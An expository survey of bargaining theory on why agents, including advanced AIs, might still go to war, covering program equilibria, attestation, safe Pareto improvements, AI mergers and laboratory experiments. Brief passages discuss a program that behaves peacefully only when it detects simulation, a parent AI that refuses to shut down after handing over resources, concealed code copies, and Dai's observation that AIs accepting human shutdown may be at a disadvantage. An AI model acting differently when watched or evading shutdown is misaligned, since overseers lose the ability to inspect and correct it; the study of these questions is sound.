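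The arbitrator bases the award on a war in which Alice is unprepared, but she would prepare before fighting if she turned down an offer. Basing the award on a war with a prepared Alice wouldn't prevent war either, because she would then get 20 every time, and a Bob with the exploit would rather attack at once, losing only 6 on average. The exploit works only as a surprise, and any offer Bob makes gives Alice time to prepare. If preparing reduced Alice's payoff by more than 8 instead of 3, she would accept arbitration and there would be no war.

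The counterexample depends on Alice being free to refuse after she hears the offer. Suppose instead that both could bind themselves to arbitration at the outset. Alice would average 10, compared with at most 8 in any of the 17 equilibria, and Bob would average −10, compared with at most −13, so both would sign. The game therefore doesn't refute the proposal for agents that can bind themselves early enough, but it shows that even an honest and perfectly informed arbitrator can't make up for lacking that ability.

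### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how such a binding promise could work between computer programs. In the prisoner's dilemma about surprise attacks, each state gets 50 if neither attacks and 30 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 70 and its victim 10. Suppose each state hands its decision to a program that can read the other's code, and both submit this one:

```
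If the other program's code is identical to mine: do not attack
Otherwise: attack
```

The programs match, so neither attacks and each state gets 50. A state that submitted anything else would face an attack and could get at most 30. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Always attacking is also an equilibrium.

This program is brittle, because two peaceful programs that differ by a single comma will attack each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) surveys attempts to fix this. One kind of program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two of these programs meet, the reasoning seems circular because each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both find their proofs, so both cooperate.

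Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program that uses simulation:

```
With probability 5%: do not attack
Otherwise: simulate the other program playing against me, and do what it does
```

When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which in turn simulates the first. Each simulation has a 5% chance of choosing peace without simulating further, so the chain ends after about twenty levels on average, and each level above copies the peaceful choice. A program that always attacks meets a peaceful response only 5% of the time, so it averages 32, compared with 50 for cooperating.

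DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this program to cover secrets as well as actions, so agents can disclose their secrets safely without submitting identical devices. The extended program still lets cheats gain a little. If the most any player can get is 100, and the program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, a cheat can gain at most slightly more than 2. The programs also must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that detected it was being simulated could act peacefully in the simulation and attack in reality.

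The theorem by Kalai and colleagues that supports the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of causes extends Tennenholtz's idea from programs to any device that makes one side's commitment depend on the other's. Such devices would solve the commitment problem in the two-pie example, because the rising side's device would commit it to the 1.5 to 0.5 split tomorrow if the declining side's device committed that side not to attack today. But the theorem doesn't determine which deal the sides make. In the original example, every division that gives A between 50 and 70 is an equilibrium for some pair of devices, so A and B may still submit devices that require different divisions.

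### Who vouches for the code

All of this assumes that an agent runs the code it shows. The participant in the first LessWrong discussion who expected advanced agents to fight worried that it might not, and the theorems don't address that worry.

Remote attestation is a partial answer, in which a secure chip signs a statement of which program it is running. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have broken several such systems by watching a chip's timing or its use of memory. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Two companies can buy from the same one, but Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack maximisers could not, because they come from different galaxies.

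Showing a rival genuine code isn't enough either if that code doesn't control all the weapons. An agent could reveal its real program and keep a second copy elsewhere, with its own missiles and no commitments. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion concluded that each side would have to prove that a neutral arbiter controlled all the relevant resources, which amounts to merging before bargaining begins. The commenter who started the argument had suggested a milder version, in which an agent builds its successor while the other watches.

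*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that can bind themselves without reading each other's code. Each agent proposes an action, looks at the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the proposals bind them, and if any one refuses, all choose freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium that is better for both agents than mutual defection. But the environment enforces the commitments. Between sovereign agents, someone would have to build that environment, and both sides would have to trust it.

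### Making the clash less harmful

Even perfect commitments can be incompatible, as when A binds itself to demanding 65 and B to demanding 45. The two might agree beforehand on a compromise, but each may expect to get its way without one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates this difficulty with two people who can either play Chicken or receive $5 each. Whether they should take the money depends on how they would play Chicken, and they may disagree about that.

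Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement as a way around this disagreement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the sides would have played.

Making the war less destructive isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose A and B agree that if their demands clash, they will fight a limited war that leaves A with 56 and B with 36, instead of a full war that leaves them with 50 and 30. A would get 55 by giving in to B's commitment, and B would get 35 by giving in to A's. Each therefore does better to commit whatever the other does, so they fight the limited war and get 56 and 36, instead of the 60 and 40 they would have had if neither had committed.

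The game's outcomes have to improve together, so that no player has a reason to play differently. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which the second player can also concede. Conceding would give the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this, since swerving is always better for it, but the outcome is useful because it has the largest total payoff. The players agree to choose between daring and swerving as usual, but to treat these choices as tokens that determine their real actions and payments.

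| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic problem stays the same. In both games, a player does better by daring if the probability that the other dares is below one sixth. A player with any view about how the original game would have gone can therefore expect the new one to go the same way, with a result at least as good for both.

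This requires spare value to hand out, and A and B have none. Each of their peaceful outcomes already divides the full 100, so one side can gain only if the other loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. Suppose that when the demands clash, A and B settle peacefully but keep only what war would have left them, 50 and 30, and give the remaining 20 to the outsider. Their incentives are the same as before, but the 20 is no longer destroyed. If the outsider expects a clash one time in four, it should be willing to pay 5 in advance for the right to receive the 20. A and B split the 5 equally, which raises their average payoffs from 57.5 and 37.5 to 60 and 40.

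The outsider profits from a clash, so the scheme requires that the outsider be unable to provoke one. It also requires that A and B make no other commitments before the sale, because they could use those commitments to make a clash more likely and so raise the price.

Other researchers have relaxed different assumptions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers programs that renegotiate when their first choices clash, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify only afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tried several methods on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, but also tended to make the players disagree more about which improvement to choose. That disagreement is also a bargaining problem, but the players are now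 bargaining over how to share a gain, and the worst they can do is the original game.

### Why capable agents might still fail

The theorems apply to agents that already have these abilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that AI systems may have to get through a dangerous period before they acquire them. An opaque AI might know how to build a successor that its rivals could inspect, but the work might take months, and a rival that spent those months on weapons would gain a decisive lead. AI systems might also become able to start a catastrophic war well before they can redesign themselves or understand how another AI works. Until then, they would be hardly better than governments at proving what they know or keeping their promises.

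DiGiovanni and Clifton add that a commitment may be hard to recognise when it lies in the parameters of a neural network. Systems that different developers trained separately may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it. More intelligence would presumably help, but each agent would also have a more complicated agent to read.

Some limits may apply at any level of intelligence. A civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running an enormous simulation, and the rival would still have to check that the civilisation had supplied the real details. Reasoning about commitments can also be hard. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) considers irrevocable commitments that can depend on each other. Finding the equilibrium is PSPACE-hard in general, so most computer scientists would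 expect no method to solve it quickly in every case. But there is a fast method for two agents when nothing is hidden, so the obstacle is greatest for large groups and for agents with secrets.

Commitment also has coercive uses. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, count commitment among the main abilities that AI systems need in order to cooperate, and warn that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones. It takes only a small change to turn Tennenholtz's program into a threat:

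```
If the other program gives me 69 of the 100: do not attack
Otherwise: attack
```

Without a binding program, B could ignore this threat, since A would rather settle for 60 than fight for 50. If A has such a program, B does better to hand over the 69 and keep 31 than to fight for 30, unless B has already bound itself to refuse. So a partial improvement in the ability to commit and disclose could make conflict worse, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would end the wars that come from secrets and unenforceable promises.

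## Theory: merging two agents with different goals into one

Two agents that sign a treaty both continue to exist, so either may later find a way to break it. The values handshake would avoid this by replacing both with a single successor.

The merger has four steps. The two AIs first agree on how a war between them would probably go. They then use those odds to decide how much weight their successor should give each goal. Next, they build the successor together so that each can check its design. Finally, they give it all their resources and shut down.

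### What a merger adds to a treaty

Dai started from the choice that companies face between trading and merging. Trading partners have to bargain, enforce their contracts and miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merged company avoids some of these problems but must always keep its managers and staff from pursuing their own interests. Two AIs that merged could avoid that problem too, because their successor would want what they had designed it to want. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it, and Dai expected this to be much easier than checking what code an existing AI is running.

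A successor can also put each resource to its best use. Suppose the AIs dispute two regions. North has enough material for 100 paperclips or 50 thumbtacks, and South has enough for 50 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI gets 60% of each region and the thumbtack AI gets 40%, they make 90 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. A successor could use all of North for paperclips and all of South for thumbtacks, and make 100 of each.

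A treaty that gave North to one AI and South to the other would work just as well as the merger. The merger has a clearer advantage when there are millions of regions, or when nobody knows yet what each region is good for, because the successor can change its plans without reopening negotiations. The successor would also deal with any third party as a single agent.

### Adding up two goals

In Alexander's proposal, the merged agent pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix, while in Dai's it maximises a weighted average of the two original agents' utility functions. These proposals can lead to very different results, even though they sound alike.

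The case for a weighted average comes from a theorem by Harsanyi, which Mongin (1994) restates and extends. Suppose the parents and the successor all maximize expected utility, and the successor is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both parents are. Then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of the parents' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

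The successor must be indifferent between two outcomes whenever both parents are, so its utility for an outcome can depend only on the parents' utilities for it. For the successor and both parents, the utility of a lottery between two outcomes is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the parents' utilities, plus a constant, preserves these averages.

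Philosophers disagree about whether this result supports utilitarianism. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, the standard objection is that the utility numbers may have no connection to anyone's well-being. Two bargaining AIs can ignore that objection because they aren't trying to be moral.

Suppose every unit of material is equally good for paperclips and thumbtacks, and each AI's utility is the fraction of all material that goes to its product. If the successor uses a fraction *x* for paperclips and gives the goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its utility is

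0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*.

The sum is largest when *x* is 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would not agree to this, since a war would give it a 40% chance of winning. Any other unequal weights also give all the material to one side. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 however the successor divides the material, so it has no reason to prefer a 60-40 split to any other.

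To get a 60-40 mix, the successor can instead maximise the product *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4. At the maximum, 0.6/*x* equals 0.4/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.6.

| Share used for paperclips | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0 |

Other rules also work. For example, the successor could always help whichever goal is furthest below its agreed share. *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a forum post on Harsanyi's theorem, notes that with suitable weights, such a rule can select any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

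### What the weights mean for the bargain

The AIs therefore have to first choose an outcome that both prefer to war and then look for weights that lead to it, rather than use their odds of winning a war as the weights in the sum. In the example with two regions, any weight on paperclips between one third and two thirds leads the successor to make 100 of each, while a weight of 0.7 leads it to turn both regions into paperclips. A small change in the weights may therefore have no effect, or it may leave one side with nothing.

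The weights also mean nothing until the AIs agree on a scale for their utility functions. If we double every number in the paperclip AI's utility function, its preferences stay the same but its influence on the sum doubles. Mongin (2010) describes a related objection by the economist Amartya Sen, that one can't determine the weights independently of the utility functions. In *Gains from trade*, a researcher recalls an attempt at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to find a single way of merging competing goals or moral theories. Every way of setting the weights had problems, and the researcher found even the one with the most good properties very silly. That method sets each side's best attainable outcome to 1 and its worst to 0.

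The product avoids the problem of scale, because doubling one side's numbers doubles every product and leaves the best division unchanged. But maximising the expected product can lead the successor to act against a preference both parents share. Suppose the successor can either produce 45 units for each parent or toss a fair coin to decide which parent gets 100. Both parents prefer the coin toss, which is worth 50 to each on average. The successor prefers the safe option, because the product is zero whichever way the coin lands. Harsanyi's theorem implies that such cases must exist whenever the successor maximises the expected value of something other than a weighted sum.

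The AIs could avoid it by drawing lots before they build anything. They would build a pure paperclip maximiser with 60% probability, and a pure thumbtack maximiser otherwise. Dai later described a case in which two AIs need a lottery like this. Each wants at least 60% of the universe for its own product and cares about nothing else, so an even split is worthless to both. A successor that added their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly easier to achieve, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Tossing a fair coin before building the successor would give each AI about an even chance of getting what it wants.

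*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests another remedy, which is to alter the parents' utility functions very slightly so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. A weighted sum can then pick out a particular division, and both sides lose only a tiny amount.

### When the parents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that the parents agree on the probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what an efficient successor would do when the parents disagree. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

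If the robot splits the cake equally, Alice and Bob get 20 each. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet. A robot with fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities couldn't provide it, because the cake's colour wouldn't affect how it valued each division.

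Critch and Russell prove that an efficient successor must use each parent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that parent, and must multiply each parent's weight by the probability that parent gave to what the successor has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her weight is now nine times his, so she gets the whole cake. If the parents have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

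This improves on Dai's original suggestion to average the parents' beliefs as well as their utilities. With averaged beliefs and equal weights, the robot would split the cake and leave each parent with 20.

The weights can shift a lot. Suppose that each day one parent assigns 60% probability to the outcome that occurs, and the other assigns it 50%. The better predictor's weight relative to the other's grows about sixfold after ten days and more than two hundredfold after thirty. When they agreed to merge, both parents wanted weight to shift toward the better predictor, because each expected to be the better one.

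Such bets might prevent some wars between agents with different prior probabilities. In the earlier case of two AIs that are each 90% sure of winning, each would value war at 80 if the prize were worth 100 and fighting reduced its payoff by 10. No fixed division satisfies both. But if they disagree just as strongly about the result of some experiment, they can build a successor that gives everything to whichever of them predicts it correctly, and each expects 90 from this deal. Critch and Russell caution that such a contract works only if the parties still uphold it after the bet is settled. A completed merger helps here because the loser has already given up its resources.

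Both papers assume that each parent knows the other's beliefs and has already learned what it can from them. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should first change her estimate or offer him a larger weight in exchange for the evidence.

### Bargaining over the successor

Private information causes the same trouble in a merger as in a treaty. If A doesn't know how much war would harm B, it may still gamble by proposing a successor that gives B's goal too little weight, and B may then fight. Critch also notes that a party may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal in order to get more weight.

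Merging also gives the parties something new to lie about, since the terms may depend on what they want. In the earlier example, the Nash bargaining solution gave A about 67% of the prize because A's utility equalled its share, while B's was the square root of its share. If B could convince A that its utility also equalled its share, they would split the prize equally. AIs that could reveal their utility functions would remove this temptation. Dai suggests that such access would also make formal bargaining solutions easier to use, though the parties would still have to agree on which one.

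The prospect of a merger can also encourage both sides to arm. In the basic example, where war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, an equal division of the gains from peace gives A 60 and B 40. Suppose each side can pay 10 for a weapon that would raise the other's losses in a war from 10 to 40. If only B buys one, A's war payoff falls to 20 while B's stays at 30. Dividing the gains equally then gives A 45 and B 55, which leaves B with 45 after paying for the weapon. The table shows what each side gets from the merger in each case, minus the price of any weapon it buys.

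| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 45, B gets 45 |
| A arms | A gets 65, B gets 25 | A gets 50, B gets 30 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. When both arm, the weapons cancel out, and A and B are left with 50 and 30, the same as they would have expected from the original war, even though they never fight.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion raised this worry, and the commenter replied that the AIs needn't build the weapons, because they could take into account what each would be able to build. If the paperclip AI could build a button that would destroy half of what the other side valued, the merged AI would care more about paperclips. This would avoid the arms race, but only if each side can commit itself before arming and can see what the other could build. Alexander's AIs come from different galaxies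 and would have to choose their weapons before they met. Even if the reply is right, an agent's share still depends partly on how much harm it could do.

### Building the successor and handing over

Another objection is that real AI systems may have no utility function to combine. A neural network's goals might be spread through millions of parameters and mixed with everything else it has learned. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai gives combining utility functions as only one example of how AIs could merge. When others pressed the objection, he answered that the AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals. Failing that, they could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise between theirs.

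Building a successor jointly doesn't require separable utility functions, but both AIs must know how to give a new mind the goals they intend and be able to tell whether they have succeeded. Dai thinks AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would find this easier. An AI that cared about many things it could not state precisely could lose more from a design mistake.

The handover creates further risks. The LessWrong commenter imagined that both AIs would monitor the place where they built the successor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. The other participant pointed out that one of them might not shut down. By then the successor should hold nearly everything, so a surviving parent would have little power. The danger is greater earlier, when the successor is still weak and one parent may have given up more than the other. Small alternating transfers would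 limit what a parent could gain by cheating at any step. The commenter thought the AIs could also arrange for any deviation to help the other side, for instance by designing the successor to support whichever parent had kept to the schedule. These safeguards would fail against a parent with a large hidden reserve, so each side must still be able to verify what the other owns.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Groups could keep combining in this way until only two were left, and then there would be nobody to act as the third party.

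A merger between AIs would not necessarily bring peace to anyone else. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws among themselves as with people. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai adds that an AI which lets people shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, AIs under human control may therefore be at a disadvantage.

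### The wider case for compromise

Besides avoiding the losses of war, compromise can benefit both sides when they care most about different things. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of taking control of the future and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for both. The ecologists may care most about large animals and the diversity of species. If the welfarists eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that matter least to the ecologists, both sides might get about 60.

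This works because neither side's wishes are the exact reverse of the other's. Tomasik also considers a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. If a compromise can give the welfarists any value *w* and the ecologists 100 − *w*²/100, the Nash bargaining solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

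Other gains come from trading resources or reducing risk. An AI that needs iron for paperclips might trade stars for planets, while one that runs simulations of happy minds might prefer stars for their energy. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself would much rather have a guaranteed small share of the universe than a small chance of getting all of it.

The AIs in Alexander's story have less to gain from merging. As Tomasik notes, if two goals are completely exclusive and both sides are risk-neutral, each is indifferent between a guaranteed share of the resources and a probability, equal to that share, of winning everything. If the resources are also interchangeable, a merger can mainly save what the conflict itself would use up or destroy.

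Merging might still be easier to enforce than a division of territory. A message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and inspectors might never return. Tomasik therefore thinks the factions should settle their differences before they send out the first probes. They could give every probe the same compromise goals, so that no faction would have a reason to colonise more than its share. He adds that this assumes the probes could preserve their goals for billions of years, which seems very hard.

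In Forethought's more recent *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that future groups with different moral views could gain enormously by trading. One group might want a comfortable version of ordinary human life, and another might want to create as much happiness as possible. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took every other reachable galaxy, both might get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also create what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods. For example, if some people value only bliss and others mostly wisdom, they could together create beings with plenty of both.

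They think such gains are much less likely between agents that always want more resources and have very specific uses for them. Two people who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. So greater intelligence might make compromise harder if it led agents to develop more exact ideas about the best use of every galaxy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that threats could cancel the gains. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Even rare threats could outweigh everything else if harm is much easier to produce than good. If agents spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit did a hundred times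 as much harm as a unit of the other 99% did good, the total harm would slightly exceed the total good. Superintelligence might make contracts impossible to break, which would help agents trade, but the same ability would make Alice's threat more believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

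## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can come close to rerunning a crisis with one cause of war removed, which historians can't do. They can give some players a binding treaty and others the same dispute without one, then compare the number of fights.

### Switching the commitment problem on and off

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, had paid players bargain in a laboratory. In each game, two players lead countries A and B, which dispute a prize worth 10 points. A war costs each player 2 points. In the first stage the countries are equally strong, and a war would split the prize 5–5. In the second stage A has become stronger, and a war would split it 7–3. A names the share it wants in the first stage, and B either agrees or fights. If B agrees, A confirms its demand in the second stage, and B again agrees or fights.

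Quek varied whether A's first demand was enforced and whether players knew what a war would cost their opponent. With enforcement, the computer held A to that demand, while without it A could demand more in the second stage. Players who didn't know their opponent's cost knew only that the computer had picked it from 0 to 4. According to the instructions in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War*, players had five rounds with enforcement and five without, and changed opponents after every round.

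Suppose both sides care only about points and know how many points a war would take from each of them. B can get 5 − 2 = 3 by fighting in the first stage. With enforcement, A can demand 7 and leave B with 3, so B has no reason to fight. Without enforcement, A can wait until the second stage, when B would get only 3 − 2 = 1 from a war, and then demand 9. B expects this and fights in the first stage. Each side ends up with 3, although A would have preferred a binding deal that gave it 7 and B the same 3.

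| | Prediction if costs are known | Prediction if costs are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| With enforcement | No war | Some risk of war |
| Without enforcement | Certain war | Certain war |

Removing outside enforcement of promises made war much more frequent, even though the prize, the costs and the shift in power stayed the same. This is good evidence that the commitment problem leads real people to fight.

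Without enforcement, theory predicts that B will always fight, but a real B might agree, because it fails to look ahead or because trusting A can be a reasonable bet. Suppose A proposes an equal split, and B thinks A might keep its word but will otherwise demand 9. Agreeing gives B 5 points if A is honest and 1 if it isn't, so B does better by agreeing if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to be honest. The theory rules this out by assuming that A cares only about points.

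### Wars that theory does not predict

With enforcement and known costs, theory predicts no war, so any war that breaks out needs another explanation. Some wars could be A's mistake. If A demanded 8, B could expect only 2 from peace and would be right to fight for 3. Others could be B's mistake, such as refusing a share of 4.

Fairness could also explain these wars, because B loses nothing by refusing the demand that theory recommends A make. If A asks for 7, B gets 3 whether it agrees or fights, but a war leaves A with 3 as well. Anyone who even slightly dislikes unequal outcomes, or who enjoys hurting a greedy opponent, would choose war. We can't tell these motives apart from the overall rate of war. Knowing which offers the Bs refused would help, since a refusal of 5–5 is hard to explain by fairness. More intelligence should reduce the mistakes, but an intelligent B could still prefer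 3–3 to 7–3, and an intelligent A would foresee this and ask for less.

Quek found no significant difference between games with and without private information, but this is weaker evidence against the information problem than it looks. Without enforcement, war is certain in theory whether or not costs are hidden, so hiding them can't make it more likely. With enforcement, an A whose own cost is 2 does best on average by demanding 6 or 7, which it expects to lead to war 20% or 40% of the time. But the instructions gave players a cost of 2 in the hidden version as well, and a B with that cost has no reason to refuse either demand. So two players who followed the theory would never have fought, even though A thought it was risking war. Hidden information would have had a better chance to cause wars if some Bs had really had a cost of 0.

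### Paying the other side not to fight

In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), two students compete for a prize worth 60, and each chooses how much to spend on fighting for it. If one spends 20 and the other 10, the first has a two-thirds chance of winning, and neither gets back what they spent. In equilibrium each spends 15 and expects a net gain of 15, so together they waste half the prize's value.

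In one version, the first player could offer the second a payment to stay out, and accepting was binding. The first player should then offer 15, and the second should take it. In another version, the second player could take the money and fight anyway. A selfish second player would always do both, so the first player should offer nothing. The 104 students each played 30 rounds of only one version, with changing partners.

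| | No payments | Non-binding payments | Binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that avoided a fight | None | 14% | 68% |
| Average spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| What the pair kept, in theory | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| What the pair kept, on average | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |

Without payments, the students spent nearly twice the theoretical amount and wasted almost the whole prize. About half of that waste would have occurred even between perfect reasoners. The rest came from overspending, which earlier experiments had also found. Overspending shrinks with practice but doesn't go away. Researchers have attributed it to limited reasoning, misjudged odds and the pleasure of winning. Greater intelligence would presumably help with the first two.

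In this game, being able to make binding agreements helped players more than perfect rationality would have. Ordinary students with binding agreements kept an average of 42.8 of the 60 points, while perfectly rational players in the version without them would have kept only 30.

Binding offers still failed about a third of the time. The average offer was 26.2, far above the theoretical prediction of 15, and pairs who fought after a refusal were left with about 3.5 points each. Most players who refused must therefore have ended up with fewer points than if they had accepted. They may have underestimated how much they would lose by fighting, or objected to getting less than half.

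Non-binding offers also worked better than expected. More than two-thirds of the first players offered something, and some of the second players accepted the money and didn't fight, even though they were free to. Most of the gain came from players spending less on fights rather than avoiding them. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that an offer may signal a wish to cooperate, which would fit the finding that players spent less on fighting after larger offers.

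### When a long future leads to fighting

People often cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a case where theory predicts the opposite. Two players divided a prize in every round, and one of them was about to become weaker.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100 a round, a war costs each side 10 and decides who gets the prize from then on, and the weakening side's chance of winning is about to fall from 70% to 30%. In a single round, war is worth 60 to that side, which its rival can easily offer. Now suppose that after each round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so the game lasts four rounds on average. Fighting at once is worth 4 × 70 − 10 = 270. If the weakening side waits, it can get at most 100 now, and its war payoff in the next round will be only 4 × 30 − 10 = 110.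 If the rival makes the offers, waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 0.75 × 110 = 182.5, so the weakening side should fight.

Tingley paid players according to how well they did. Bargaining broke down more often when further rounds were more likely, and this effect was especially clear once players had some experience with the game. If confusion had caused the breakdowns, one would expect experience to weaken the effect.

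This can happen even when neither side is weakening. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014), the two sides are identical and have no secrets from each other. Both pay for arms in every round, whether they settle or fight, but a fight eliminates the loser and lets the winner collect every later prize unchallenged. This resembles Powell's case in which deterrence costs more than war.

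Suppose the prize is 100 a round and each side spends 10 on arms, so a settlement leaves each with 40. A fight destroys half of the current prize, which lowers each side's average payoff in that round to 15. In later rounds the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, for an average of 50. Fighting therefore lowers each side's average payoff by 25 now and raises it by 10 in every later round. Fighting is the better choice if the players expect more than two and a half further rounds, which means the chance of another round must be above about 71%.

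In the experiment, students chose between settling for a guaranteed payoff and gambling on a fight. They fought more often when further rounds were more likely, and the difference was clearest in comparison with single-round games. In a follow-up experiment, *The Costs of Conflict*, destruction increased with the amount of arms, and players cooperated more.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Unlike the experiments above, *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) sorted players by ability. The project had 792 participants. In the main comparison, students took Raven's test, in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. When they came back two days later, the experimenters put higher scorers together in some sessions and lower scorers in others, without telling them why.

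One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did, while a player who betrayed a cooperative partner got 50 and left the partner with 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so players could expect three more rounds on average. Betrayal therefore gained a player 2 points immediately, but if it ended cooperation for good, the player lost 23 points in each later round.

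The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring groups. People in both reported similar motives for cooperating, so the higher scorers don't seem to have been nicer people.

Proto and colleagues found the same pattern in a game much like Chicken. If both players compromised, each got 48. If only one pressed for more, that player got 52 and the other got 12. If both pressed, each got 10. Players with higher intelligence scores settled on the compromise more often than those with lower scores, and the gap widened over time.

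They favour the explanation that lower scorers more often fail to carry out a good strategy, even when they understand it. In their model, the chance of choosing the worse of two actions is 1/(1 + *e*^(*λd*)), where *d* is the difference in value between the actions and *λ* rises with intelligence. If *λd* is 1, a player errs 27% of the time, and if it is 3, only about 5% of the time. When the two actions are equally good, *d* is zero and the player picks each half the time, however intelligent they are. In Quek's enforced game, B does equally well by accepting or refusing a 7–3 demand, so the model predicts that B would refuse it half the time. A more intelligent A would leave B a little more to make refusal less likely.

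In sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, cooperation rose among both. In sessions with only lower scorers, cooperation was about 14 percent lower than in mixed sessions, so players earned about 3.5 fewer points a round. Sessions with only higher scorers did not differ significantly from mixed ones. Proto and colleagues think the higher scorers may have taught the others to cooperate.

These are the best experimental results for the claim that smarter agents fight less, and they come from games where lasting cooperation is an equilibrium. The higher scorers were better at giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. In the games of Tingley and of McBride and Skaperdas, caring about later gains is a reason to attack, so higher scorers might fight more. It would be worth testing this by sorting players by score before they play those games.

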